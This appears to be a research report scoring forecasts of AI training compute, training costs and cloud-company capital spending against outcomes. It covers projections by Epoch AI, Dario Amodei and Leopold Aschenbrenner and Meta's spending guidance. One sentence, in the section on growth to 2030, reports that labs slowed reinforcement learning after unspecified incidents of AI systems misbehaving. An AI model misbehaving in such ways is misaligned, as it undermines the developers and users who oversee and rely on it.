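The projection concerns the largest training runs, which generally produced the best models until about 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. Growth of four to five times a year would have multiplied compute by 32 to 56 over that period.

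The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for several models with GPT-4 and with what the rule gives for their release dates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 5.0 to 6.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | 5.7 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 | 14 to 22 |
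| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 | 14 to 22 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | 14 to 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | 20 to 33 |

Grok 3 was almost exactly on the line, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same month, was at about a tenth of the projected level. Several of these figures are rough, because Epoch AI inferred the compute of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 from test scores and calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The low figures for the two Sonnet models have some independent support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and comments from the company suggest the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

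GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first numbered GPT model to take less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training becoming a better use of extra compute than pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer rewards good answers. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, which made additional post-training far more productive.

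Epoch AI estimates that the new methods allowed a model to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million, which cuts the total to about a ninth. Epoch AI warns that the one-tenth estimate comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because it lacked the time to apply its more efficient training method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments, which run slowly on a large model, and a stock of good problems that takes months to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had probably found GPT-4.5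 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that this would have been a disaster from the company's point of view.

GPT-5's final training run shrank, but OpenAI did not use less computing overall, because it used more for experiments. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Forecasters would therefore have gone wrong if they had estimated chip demand from GPT-5's training compute alone, or that training compute from OpenAI's budget alone.

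By one estimate, post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, after which further growth would take as much compute as making the whole run larger. Epoch AI therefore forecast that post-training could not keep growing at that pace for much more than a year, and that OpenAI's next flagship would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra did, using nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with a little over 4 × 10²⁶ in the highest estimates for GPT-4.5.

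Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports this from a passage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth of Grok 4's compute and at most one-thirtieth of the rule's value for December 2026.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from chip supplies and prices, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement described most, but not all, of the Claude models it released in 2026. The largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Nesov had previously guessed that the mid-sized Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he lowered that guess after the disclosure.

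Grok 4, by contrast, had the largest known training run when it appeared, but Transformer notes that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of CSET said that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Efficiency had come to explain more of the difference between companies and more of the progress over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to gains in compute efficiency rather than to more compute.

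"Training compute" has also become harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. The projection of four- to fivefold growth does not account for this, because the question rarely arose for the models it was based on.

### The 2022 projection of compute

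Epoch AI published an earlier projection in 2022, which it labeled "projections, not predictions". The projection started from the finding that training compute doubled every six months, or fourfold growth a year, and assumed that growth would eventually slow to the pace of Moore's law, with a doubling about every 20 months.

Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation of how long companies could afford the growth, using its own slower trend. It found that the growth could last about 8 years if hardware improved slowly, 12 if moderately and 18 if quickly. Epoch AI weighted these cases at 75, 20 and 5 percent and simulated 10,000 possible paths. The median for 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶.

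The simulation starts in 2022, so its value for 2025 most naturally refers to the beginning of that year. The median projection was 1.6 times the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model released by then. Six weeks into 2025, xAI announced Grok 3, which used almost six times the median and more than three times the top of the range.

Training compute records come in jumps, so a projection for any single date will be a few times too high or too low even if its growth rate is right. The 2022 range covered uncertainty about the average trend, but not jumps from events such as one company's decision to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

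The same simulation gave 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2030. The largest training run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra to reach that figure by the start of 2030. The projection looked much too low in the middle of 2025 but reasonable again by the end of 2026.

### The projections of cost

In January 2023, before reliable information about GPT-4 was public, Epoch AI published a forecast of what the most expensive training run would cost in 2025. Its best guess was $380 million, with a 90 percent interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 3 cost about $400 million and Grok 4 about $490 million, or 1.05 to 1.3 times the forecast. No other dollar forecast for 2025 came as close. Three months before it was published, the superforecasters had settled on $35 million for the end of 2024.

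The report estimated costs for 124 systems by dividing the compute used to train each one by the compute a dollar of hardware would provide, assuming 35 percent utilization and two years of use before replacement. The most expensive system in the data was Google's Minerva, at $3.3 million. Costs had grown about threefold a year. Extending that trend from Minerva gives only about $60 million for the start of 2025, less than the projected figure.

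The remaining factor of six came from adjustments. The author corrected for biases in the cost estimates and for evidence that growth would slow, and acknowledged relying partly on intuition. The author's independent impression was $200 million, and the final $380 million was an "all-things-considered" view. The wide interval and the adjustments to the starting figure improved accuracy more than the data did. The superforecasters had started from a similarly low figure and stayed close to it.

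The same forecast had training costs growing only 1.6-fold a year after 2025 (90 percent interval 1.3 to 2.0) and reaching 1 percent of US GDP around 2040. The rate was low partly because it drew on large systems from 2015 to 2022, including the AlphaGo programs, which again made early costs look high. It seems far too low compared with the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI's dashboard now gives.

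For 2026, however, the cautious forecast may be the better guide. If training GPT-6 Astra used as much computing per dollar as training Grok 4, it cost about $1 billion. If OpenAI benefited from the 49 percent yearly improvement in chips that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the cost was closer to $600 million. The cautious forecast gives about $900 million for late 2026, while 3.5-fold growth from the same starting point gives about $4 billion. This is a rough calculation from one model, and OpenAI has not published the cost.

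In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the 2023 work with a study by Cottier and colleagues, which found that the amortized cost of training was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a run would cost about $270 million in July 2025 and a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost 1.8 times the projected amount for July 2025, a level the projection would not reach until about eight months later. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly correct, the projection's timing was about right for 2027.

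### Whether growth can continue to 2030

In its May 2024 estimate, Epoch AI named four things that might slow the trend: a shortage of training data, limits on investment by companies, the supply of electricity and the production of chips. It studied these obstacles that August and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it would reach that size at the end of 2029.

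The study was about what would be possible, so events before 2030 can weaken its conclusion but can't settle whether it was right. Training compute would have to grow 3.8-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a single run by the end of 2030. In November 2026, Epoch AI still expected the main trends to continue through 2030.

Growth in the length of training runs is likely to end sooner. Epoch AI attributed the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 to yearly increases of 1.7-fold in the number of chips, 1.4-fold in the speed of each chip and 1.5-fold in the length of training runs. Longer runs therefore supplied about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

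Runs cannot lengthen forever, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and better methods. Suppose that a model must be ready on a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run of length *T* has to start *T* years before the date, with the technology of that time, so its effective compute is proportional to:

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

The best length for a training run is *T* = 1/*g*, where *g* is the combined rate at which algorithms and hardware improve. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. That gives 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, matching Epoch AI's figure. Training time has risen 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the longest runs should reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

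If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would slow to between 2.7- and 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by linking more data centers for one run. But the supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute has. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the current rate, once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth in training compute would require the largest run's share of new chips to double every year.

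In May 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to keep expanding their computing capacity faster than the world's total. This is possible at first because others hold most of the world's AI chips. But within a few years, the two companies may hold so much of that total that their growth depends on how fast manufacturers can make chips. AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thought that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes.

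Safety concerns, which none of the projections included, have become another reason for slower growth. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov adds that Anthropic has delayed a large pretraining run to January 2027, and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size in the middle of 2027 would use at most a quarter of the compute projected by four- to fivefold annual growth.

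### Epoch AI as forecaster and scorekeeper

Epoch AI made the forecast and also produced the estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4 that confirm it. Its staff had to choose values for utilization and chip-hours, which Epoch AI says they based on available hardware, published materials and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Even acting in good faith, they might have scrutinized a figure close to the expected trend less than one far from it. If Grok 4 took only a third of the estimated compute, the forecast was about three to four times too high for July 2025.

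Figures from outside Epoch AI provide a partial check on its growth rate. Training compute grew 3.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, based on their developers' disclosures. This is a lower bound for the frontier because the Llama model was smaller than the largest of its time. R&D World's count of GPU-hours for Grok 3, assuming typical utilization, implies growth of 3.9- to 4.4-fold a year since GPT-3. These results support growth of about four-fold a year up to early 2025, with less support for five-fold.

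Epoch AI has also published evidence against its projection. Its analysis of GPT-5 showed how far the leading models had fallen below the trend in the largest training runs, although Grok 4 alone would have made the projection look accurate at the time.

Missing data is a more serious problem than bias. Ritchie (2026) reported in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, published that December, that half of the models in Our World in Data's chart had no compute estimate. Almost none of the previous year's leading models had even a crude one.

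Gaps in what companies disclose already prevent anyone from checking some forecasts. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic's statement suggests that most of its 2026 models do not count toward that total, but its competitors have released dozens of models without saying which ones count. Ritchie argues that the companies could publish the numbers immediately, since they must already calculate them for regulators.

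## What laboratory leaders and insiders said training runs would cost

Unlike outside researchers, who have to estimate, the heads of AI companies know what their own training runs cost. A few have given figures in interviews, usually without saying what the figures covered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said roughly what GPT-4 had cost. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 post on training compute and later co-founded Anthropic, made several forecasts of training costs in 2023 and 2024, as high as $100 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a more detailed forecast in June 2024.

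### Altman's figure for GPT-4

At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman about the rumor that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He said it had cost more but did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

Most outside estimates for the final run alone are lower than Altman's answer, ranging from the amortized estimate of $40 million to the $79 million in Nana Bianca's *Charted*, a republished chart of training costs. Including staff and experiments raises the estimate to between $140 million and $190 million, which fits his answer. He may have been counting more than the final run, or OpenAI may have paid more for its computing than outsiders assume. The amortized estimate also has a range up to $160 million, so his remark doesn't refute it.

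### Amodei's forecasts

According to Fortune (2024), Amodei suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. He gave his reasons in Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), an interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a month later. He said the most expensive models of the time cost about $100 million, "plus or minus a factor of 2". He expected several companies to have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024, and models costing several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025. He added that faster chips would make computing grow even more than spending.

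Amodei repeated the forecast at least three times in 2024. He gave it to the journalist Ezra Klein in April, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* quotes that interview. He repeated it in June on the podcast of Norway's sovereign wealth fund (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, 2024) and in late 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

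| Date of statement | Cost of the largest models at the time | When models would cost about $1 billion | When they would cost $5 billion to $10 billion | When they would cost $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | – | 2024 | 2025 | – |
| September 2023 | $100 million, within a factor of 2 | 2024 | 2025 | – |
| April 2024 | $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3 | In training, for release by early 2025 | 2025 and 2026 | – |
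| June 2024 | $100 million | In training | 2025 to 2027 | 2025 to 2027 |
| Late 2024 | $1 billion, within a factor of 3 | Already | 2026 | 2027, for clusters |

Between August 2023 and late 2024, the forecast date for a $10 billion model slipped from 2025 to 2026. Press coverage made the timing less clear. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* opens with the claim that costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade", but quotes Amodei as saying "2025, 2026, maybe 2027".

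### One run, a year's spending or a cluster

The accuracy of these forecasts depends on what Amodei's figures were meant to cover. The table scores the September 2023 forecast under four interpretations. For 2025 it uses $5 billion, the lower of the two figures he gave Klein. Using $10 billion instead would halve the factors in the last column.

| Reading | Outcome for 2024 | Error factor ($1 billion) | Outcome for 2025 | Error factor ($5 billion) |
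|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final run | $400 million (Grok 3) | 0.4 | $490 million (Grok 4) | 0.1 |
| One run plus experiments | $880 million | 0.9 | $1.1 billion | 0.2 |
| One company's research computing for a year (OpenAI) | $5 billion | 5 | $9 billion, projected | 1.8 |
| Purchase price of the cluster | about $3.5 billion | 3.5 | $7 billion | 1.4 |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that the hardware in Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, cost $7 billion as of March 2025, when the cluster had 200,000 chips. At the same average price, the roughly 100,000 chips xAI used to pretrain Grok 3 would have cost about $3.5 billion.

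If Amodei meant one final training run, his forecast for 2024 was 2.5 times too high and his forecast for 2025 was ten times too high. With costs growing 2.4-fold a year, the first forecast was about a year early and the second was more than two and a half years early. A $10 billion run in 2025 would have cost more than OpenAI expected to spend on all its research computing that year.

Amodei's forecasts look much more accurate if they are read as prices of clusters rather than costs of training runs. The trade press adopted this reading, and Data Center Dynamics reported his late-2024 figures as the prices of future data centers. But the reading does not fit his 2023 forecast, because GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy and he said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million. He must have been pricing a run, perhaps with its experiments. The forecast matches 2025 cluster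 prices only if it switches partway through from the cost of a run to the price of a cluster.

Growth rates avoid this problem because a consistent definition cancels out. Amodei expected costs to rise 50- to 100-fold by 2025. Amortized cost rose about 12-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, and the purchase price rose about ninefold from GPT-4's cluster to Colossus. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to chart the most expensive known run. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. GPT-6 Astra's cost is roughly estimated at $600 million to $1 billion, so the first billion-dollar run may have come in 2026, two years after Amodei's first date for it.

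The second row of the table is probably the fairest to him, because he and Altman both gave figures for 2023 that were higher than the outside estimates for a final run, so both may have included experiments. If so, the 2024 forecast was almost exactly right, but the 2025 forecast was still nearly five times too high.

In late 2024, Amodei worded his estimate differently, telling Lex Fridman that most frontier companies were "operating in roughly 1 billion scale, plus or minus a factor of three", and that by 2027 they would have ambitions to build $100 billion clusters. The first statement was narrowly correct, because Grok 3's $400 million is within a factor of three of $1 billion. The second concerned only what companies would hope to build, and several had announced plans of that size by 2025. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei spoke of models costing "100 million,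 a billion, $10 billion to train, which now we're getting to". The most expensive run known at the time had cost about a twenty-fifth of $10 billion.

A company could have trained a more expensive model and kept it secret. Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that never appeared. Among released models, however, a billion-dollar run in 2024 is unlikely. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing, or about $480 million for all of its 2024 releases together.

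### What Anthropic's own models cost

In April 2024, Amodei told Klein that models then in training cost close to $1 billion. Anthropic was then training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or had recently finished, for far less. According to The Decoder, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that the model had cost "a few $10M's", that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier, and that it still led on many tests. The figure is plausible, because the compute Epoch AI estimates for the model would cost about $36 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP.

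Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and also cost a few tens of millions of dollars, about a hundredth of the "few billion" that Amodei had told Fridman to expect that year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since he was talking about the largest models and the Sonnets are mid-sized. Anthropic also said that its future models would be much bigger. Still, a forecaster who took his figures as what it cost to stay competitive would have greatly overestimated Anthropic's own training costs.

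Amodei's account of scaling in the 2023 interview helps explain why companies did not put all the new money into single runs. He said that a developer who multiplies compute by *n* should multiply both the size of the model and the amount of data by the square root of *n*. A hundredfold increase in spending would therefore produce a model about ten times larger, even before counting faster chips, and each answer would take about ten times as much computation. Amodei thought faster hardware would keep these models affordable to run for three or four years. But running models for users was already expensive. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on this at $1.8 billion, compared with $3 billion for training compute. Once better post-training offered similar gains from smaller models, a model ten times larger was hard to justify.

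### Aschenbrenner's table of clusters

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, argued that AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. One chapter has a table of the largest training cluster every two years, starting with GPT-4's. The cluster's size, measured in H100-equivalent chips, grows tenfold at each step.

Aschenbrenner used the cost of building the training cluster, which he put at about $500 million for GPT-4. In a footnote he called it a mistake to quote $100 million, because that covers only renting the chips for a few months. He argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for so short a time, and that the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. Cottier and colleagues' estimate is 1.6 times his. His starting size of 10,000 H100s was also about right, since 25,000 A100s have the peak speed of about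 7,900 H100s.

| | Forecast for 2024 | Outcome | Forecast for 2026 | Trend from Colossus to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (H100 equivalents) | 100,000 | about 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Cost | billions of dollars | about $3.5 billion | tens of billions | $24 billion |
| Power | 100 MW | about 130 MW | 1 GW | 1 GW |

The forecast in the 2024 row was accurate, though "billions" is so broad that it would have been hard to get wrong. The power figure is a better test. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity over 246 million H100-hours, or about 1.26 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw 126 megawatts.

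The 2026 figures in the last column are extrapolations, not counts of what companies built. They start from Colossus in March 2025 and extend the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, with performance doubling every nine months and cost and power doubling every year. The results nearly match Aschenbrenner's figures. The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra, suggests a somewhat smaller scale. It took a little over a third of the 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP that a million H100s would perform in 90 days at 35 percent utilization. OpenAI may have had a cluster that large and used it for other work as well.

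The same growth rate, half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, also predicted training compute fairly well. Starting from GPT-4's release, it gives 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, when Grok 4 used 1.6 times as much, and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for December 2026, which is 1.6 times too high. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from the same starting point gives figures 1.1 to 1.8 times too high for July 2025 and about four to nine times too high for December 2026.

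Aschenbrenner underestimated total AI investment. He expected it to reach about $150 billion worldwide in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026, and to pass $1 trillion in 2027. By May 2026, AI capital spending alone was approaching $1 trillion a year, about a year earlier than he had forecast.

Two published audits broadly agree with these results. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked the components of the forecast and found the pace of compute growth roughly right, with individual models up to a factor of about three above or below the trend line. Jamie Harris's evaluation of March 2026 covered the whole work, including its forecast of AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had sketched revenue reaching about $100 billion a year in 2026, and Harris counted at most $60 billion. Companies were investing more than Aschenbrenner expected while earning less, so his investment forecast seems to have predicted their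 spending better than it explained why they would spend.

In the month that Aschenbrenner published his table, Amodei predicted training costs of $10 billion and $100 billion between 2025 and 2027. Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars in about 2028. His forecast was more accurate mainly because he assumed that costs would grow threefold a year, while Amodei assumed nearly tenfold, and because all his figures measured the same kind of cost.

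### The State of AI Report's billion-dollar run

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The October 2023 edition predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion to train a single large model. The 2024 edition graded this prediction a miss and commented, "Not quite yet — let's give it another year", according to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*.

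The prediction would still have failed with another year, since Grok 4 cost about half the predicted $1 billion. The State of AI Report now describes the prediction as "overtaken by events" but names no run that cost $1 billion. No known run cost that much before 2026. If buying chips counts as training spending, however, the original grade was too harsh, because xAI's cluster for Grok 3 cost several billion dollars in 2024.

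Its earlier predictions about the size of training runs were graded more generously. The 2022 edition predicted that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as Chinchilla. The following year's edition called this a hit, citing reports that GPT-4 used 13 trillion tokens against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. That is 9.3 times as much, and the GPT-4 figure comes from a leak. The 2020 edition's prediction of a model with 10 trillion parameters was also counted as a hit, because Microsoft had demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion.

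Benaich's team grades its own predictions and warns readers to be suspicious of partial hits. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The team thinks bad timing is the most common fault in its misses, and gives the billion-dollar training run as an example.

### What insiders know and what they gain

Executives see budgets and chip orders long before outsiders do, so their statements about runs already under way are worth taking seriously. In June 2024, Amodei said that some models in training at the time cost "more like a billion" (Shibu, 2024). Grok 3, which xAI trained that year, cost 40 percent of that. The superforecasters, who lacked such inside knowledge, made a training cost forecast for the end of 2024 that was too low by a factor of 11.

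Insiders lost their advantage in longer-range forecasts. Eight months after Epoch AI forecast $380 million for 2025, Amodei forecast several billion dollars. He was much further off, even though he had inside knowledge of at least one company's plans. A budget determines what a company will do this year but is a poor guide to the year after next, when the company may not have raised the money or may have found a cheaper method.

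Amodei also had reasons to want people to believe that costs would rise. Anjney Midha, who interviewed him in September 2023, was an early contact in Anthropic's fundraising and recalled Amodei asking for $500 million to start the company. In the month of the interview, Anthropic raised up to $4 billion. A startup that expects its next model to cost ten times as much has a good argument for raising ten times as much, and the same expectation discourages rivals. Nicolai Tangen, who hosted the Norwegian podcast, said that "not many people" could take part in such a race. Aschenbrenner had a similar interest because he had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI.

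These incentives do not always favor high figures. Amodei disclosed the low cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025 while arguing that American companies did not need billions to train a strong model. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention for training one cheaply. By February 2026 he was explaining why Anthropic spent more cautiously than the hyperscalers, and he said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

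Some evidence suggests that Amodei believed his forecasts. If costs rose tenfold a year while chips improved, compute would grow slightly faster than the 11.5-fold a year that he and Hernandez measured in 2018. He was then a researcher at OpenAI, with no company of his own to finance, and he thought the trend might continue for several years. He was still forecasting growth at about that rate in 2023, although the largest training runs had fallen behind it by 2020.

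## Capital spending by the large cloud companies against guidance and analyst estimates

Meta and the other large cloud companies publish what they spend on buildings, servers and chips each quarter, so readers can compare both the companies' own guidance and financial analysts' estimates with the results. Nobody outside xAI can check what Grok 4 cost to train. Capital spending is also far larger than the cost of any training run. Grok 4's estimated $490 million was about 0.1 percent of what the large cloud companies spent in 2025.

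Analysts' estimates of the large cloud companies' capital spending were much too low in 2024 and 2025. Meta's guidance was too high in 2023, then too low in 2024 and 2025, though by less than the analysts' estimates.

### Yearly totals

*Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a series from the investment company Vanguard, gives annual totals but doesn't list the companies it counts. Its figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to $1.1 trillion. That matches the five-year total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), so the series probably covers those five.

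| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (estimate) | $777 billion | +87% |

Other totals differ somewhat from Vanguard's. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks the companies' spending on the blog Platformonomics, leaves out Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the other four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024. Their 2024 total was therefore about $250 billion, which is more than Vanguard's figure for what seem to be five companies. An estimate from the credit research firm CreditSights implies that the five spent about $450 billion in 2025, 8 percent more than Vanguard's total.

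Leases probably explain much of the difference. A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. A company can leave these leases out of its capital spending, count the full value of the equipment when the lease begins, or count the repayments as it makes them. Meta counts the repayments, which were only $850 million of its $32 billion in capital spending in 2022. The choice therefore hardly affects Meta's total, but it matters more for companies that lease a lot. Amazon's guidance for 2026 is for cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's count of its results includes finance leases. Comparing the two can make Amazon seem to be spending more than its guidance when it is not.

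The choice of year matters too, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June. *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (Buchbinder, February 2026) gave a consensus estimate of about $105 billion for Microsoft in the year to June 2026. Fitzgerald estimated at least $140 billion for the calendar year. The two estimates may also differ in how they count leases, but a six-month shift alone can change the total considerably when spending is rising this fast.

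### Meta's guidance and results

Meta's guidance is easy to check against actual spending because the company gave a dollar range for every year from 2022 to 2026 and updated it during the year. All figures in the table include repayments on finance leases. The error factor compares the result with the midpoint of the range Meta gave in January or February of the same year.

| Year | First range | Range in January or February | Range in October | Result | Error factor |
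|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $29–34 billion | $29–34 billion | $32–33 billion | $32.0 billion | 1.02 |
| 2023 | $34–39 billion | $30–33 billion | $27–29 billion | $28.1 billion | 0.89 |
| 2024 | $30–35 billion | $30–37 billion | $38–40 billion | $39.2 billion | 1.17 |
| 2025 | $60–65 billion | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion | $72 billion | 1.15 |
| 2026 | $115–135 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | – | 1.12, using October's midpoint |

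Meta's guidance for 2022 was accurate even though its capital spending rose 67 percent that year, from the $19.2 billion it reported for 2021. A company can therefore predict its own spending accurately even when that spending is growing fast.

Guidance for the following year was less accurate. Meta (2022) issued its first range for 2023, $34 to $39 billion, in October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It attributed almost all of the expected growth to AI capacity. It soon lowered the top of the range to $37 billion, and Meta (2023) cut the range to $30 to $33 billion in February 2023. By then it had laid off about 11,000 employees and canceled several data-center projects, writing off $1.3 billion. Meta spent $28.1 billion in 2023, which was 23 percent below the midpoint of the first range and almost $6 billion below its bottom.

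Meta said it made the February cut because it was switching to a cheaper data-center design that could handle both AI and other work, which meant less construction in 2023. In its third-quarter results that October, Meta listed construction at sites with the new design among the reasons spending would grow in 2024, so some of the spending cut from 2023 had only been postponed.

Capital spending by the large cloud companies fell by about $5 billion in 2023. Meta's fell by $3.9 billion, so the others together spent about as much as in 2022. 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, was the only year since 2020 in which the group's total did not grow.

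Meta then underestimated its spending for 2024 and 2025. In February 2024, it raised the top of its range for that year by $2 billion, citing its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it would need (Meta, 2024), but it spent $2 billion more than the new maximum. Its first range for 2025, given in January, was $60 to $65 billion. By October it had raised the range to $70 to $72 billion, Newsday reported. It spent $72 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which was 11 percent above the top of the January range.

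Meta's October ranges were accurate every year, but by then the company had completed three quarters and already had orders for the fourth. The first range for each year is a better test of its forecasting, though these ranges are not quite comparable because their timing changed. Until 2023, Meta gave its first range in October of the preceding year. Starting with the guidance for 2025, it waited until the January results, which gave it three more months of information.

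### What analysts expected

Analysts at banks and research firms estimate each company's capital spending when forecasting its profits, and data providers combine these estimates into a consensus. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that capital spending would grow by roughly 20 percent, but actual growth exceeded 50 percent in both years.

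The table converts this to dollars by applying 20 percent growth to Vanguard's totals. The 2026 row uses both the consensus that Goldman Sachs reported in mid-December 2025 and Vanguard's current estimate for that year.

| Year | Consensus at the start of the year | Outcome | Shortfall | Error factor | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $185 billion | $241 billion | $56 billion | 1.3 | 0.6 |
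| 2025 | $289 billion | $416 billion | $127 billion | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $777 billion (estimate) | $250 billion | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Goldman Sachs may have counted a slightly different group of companies. If spending by its group grew by just over 50 percent, the shortfalls would still be about $46 billion for 2024 and $72 billion for 2025.

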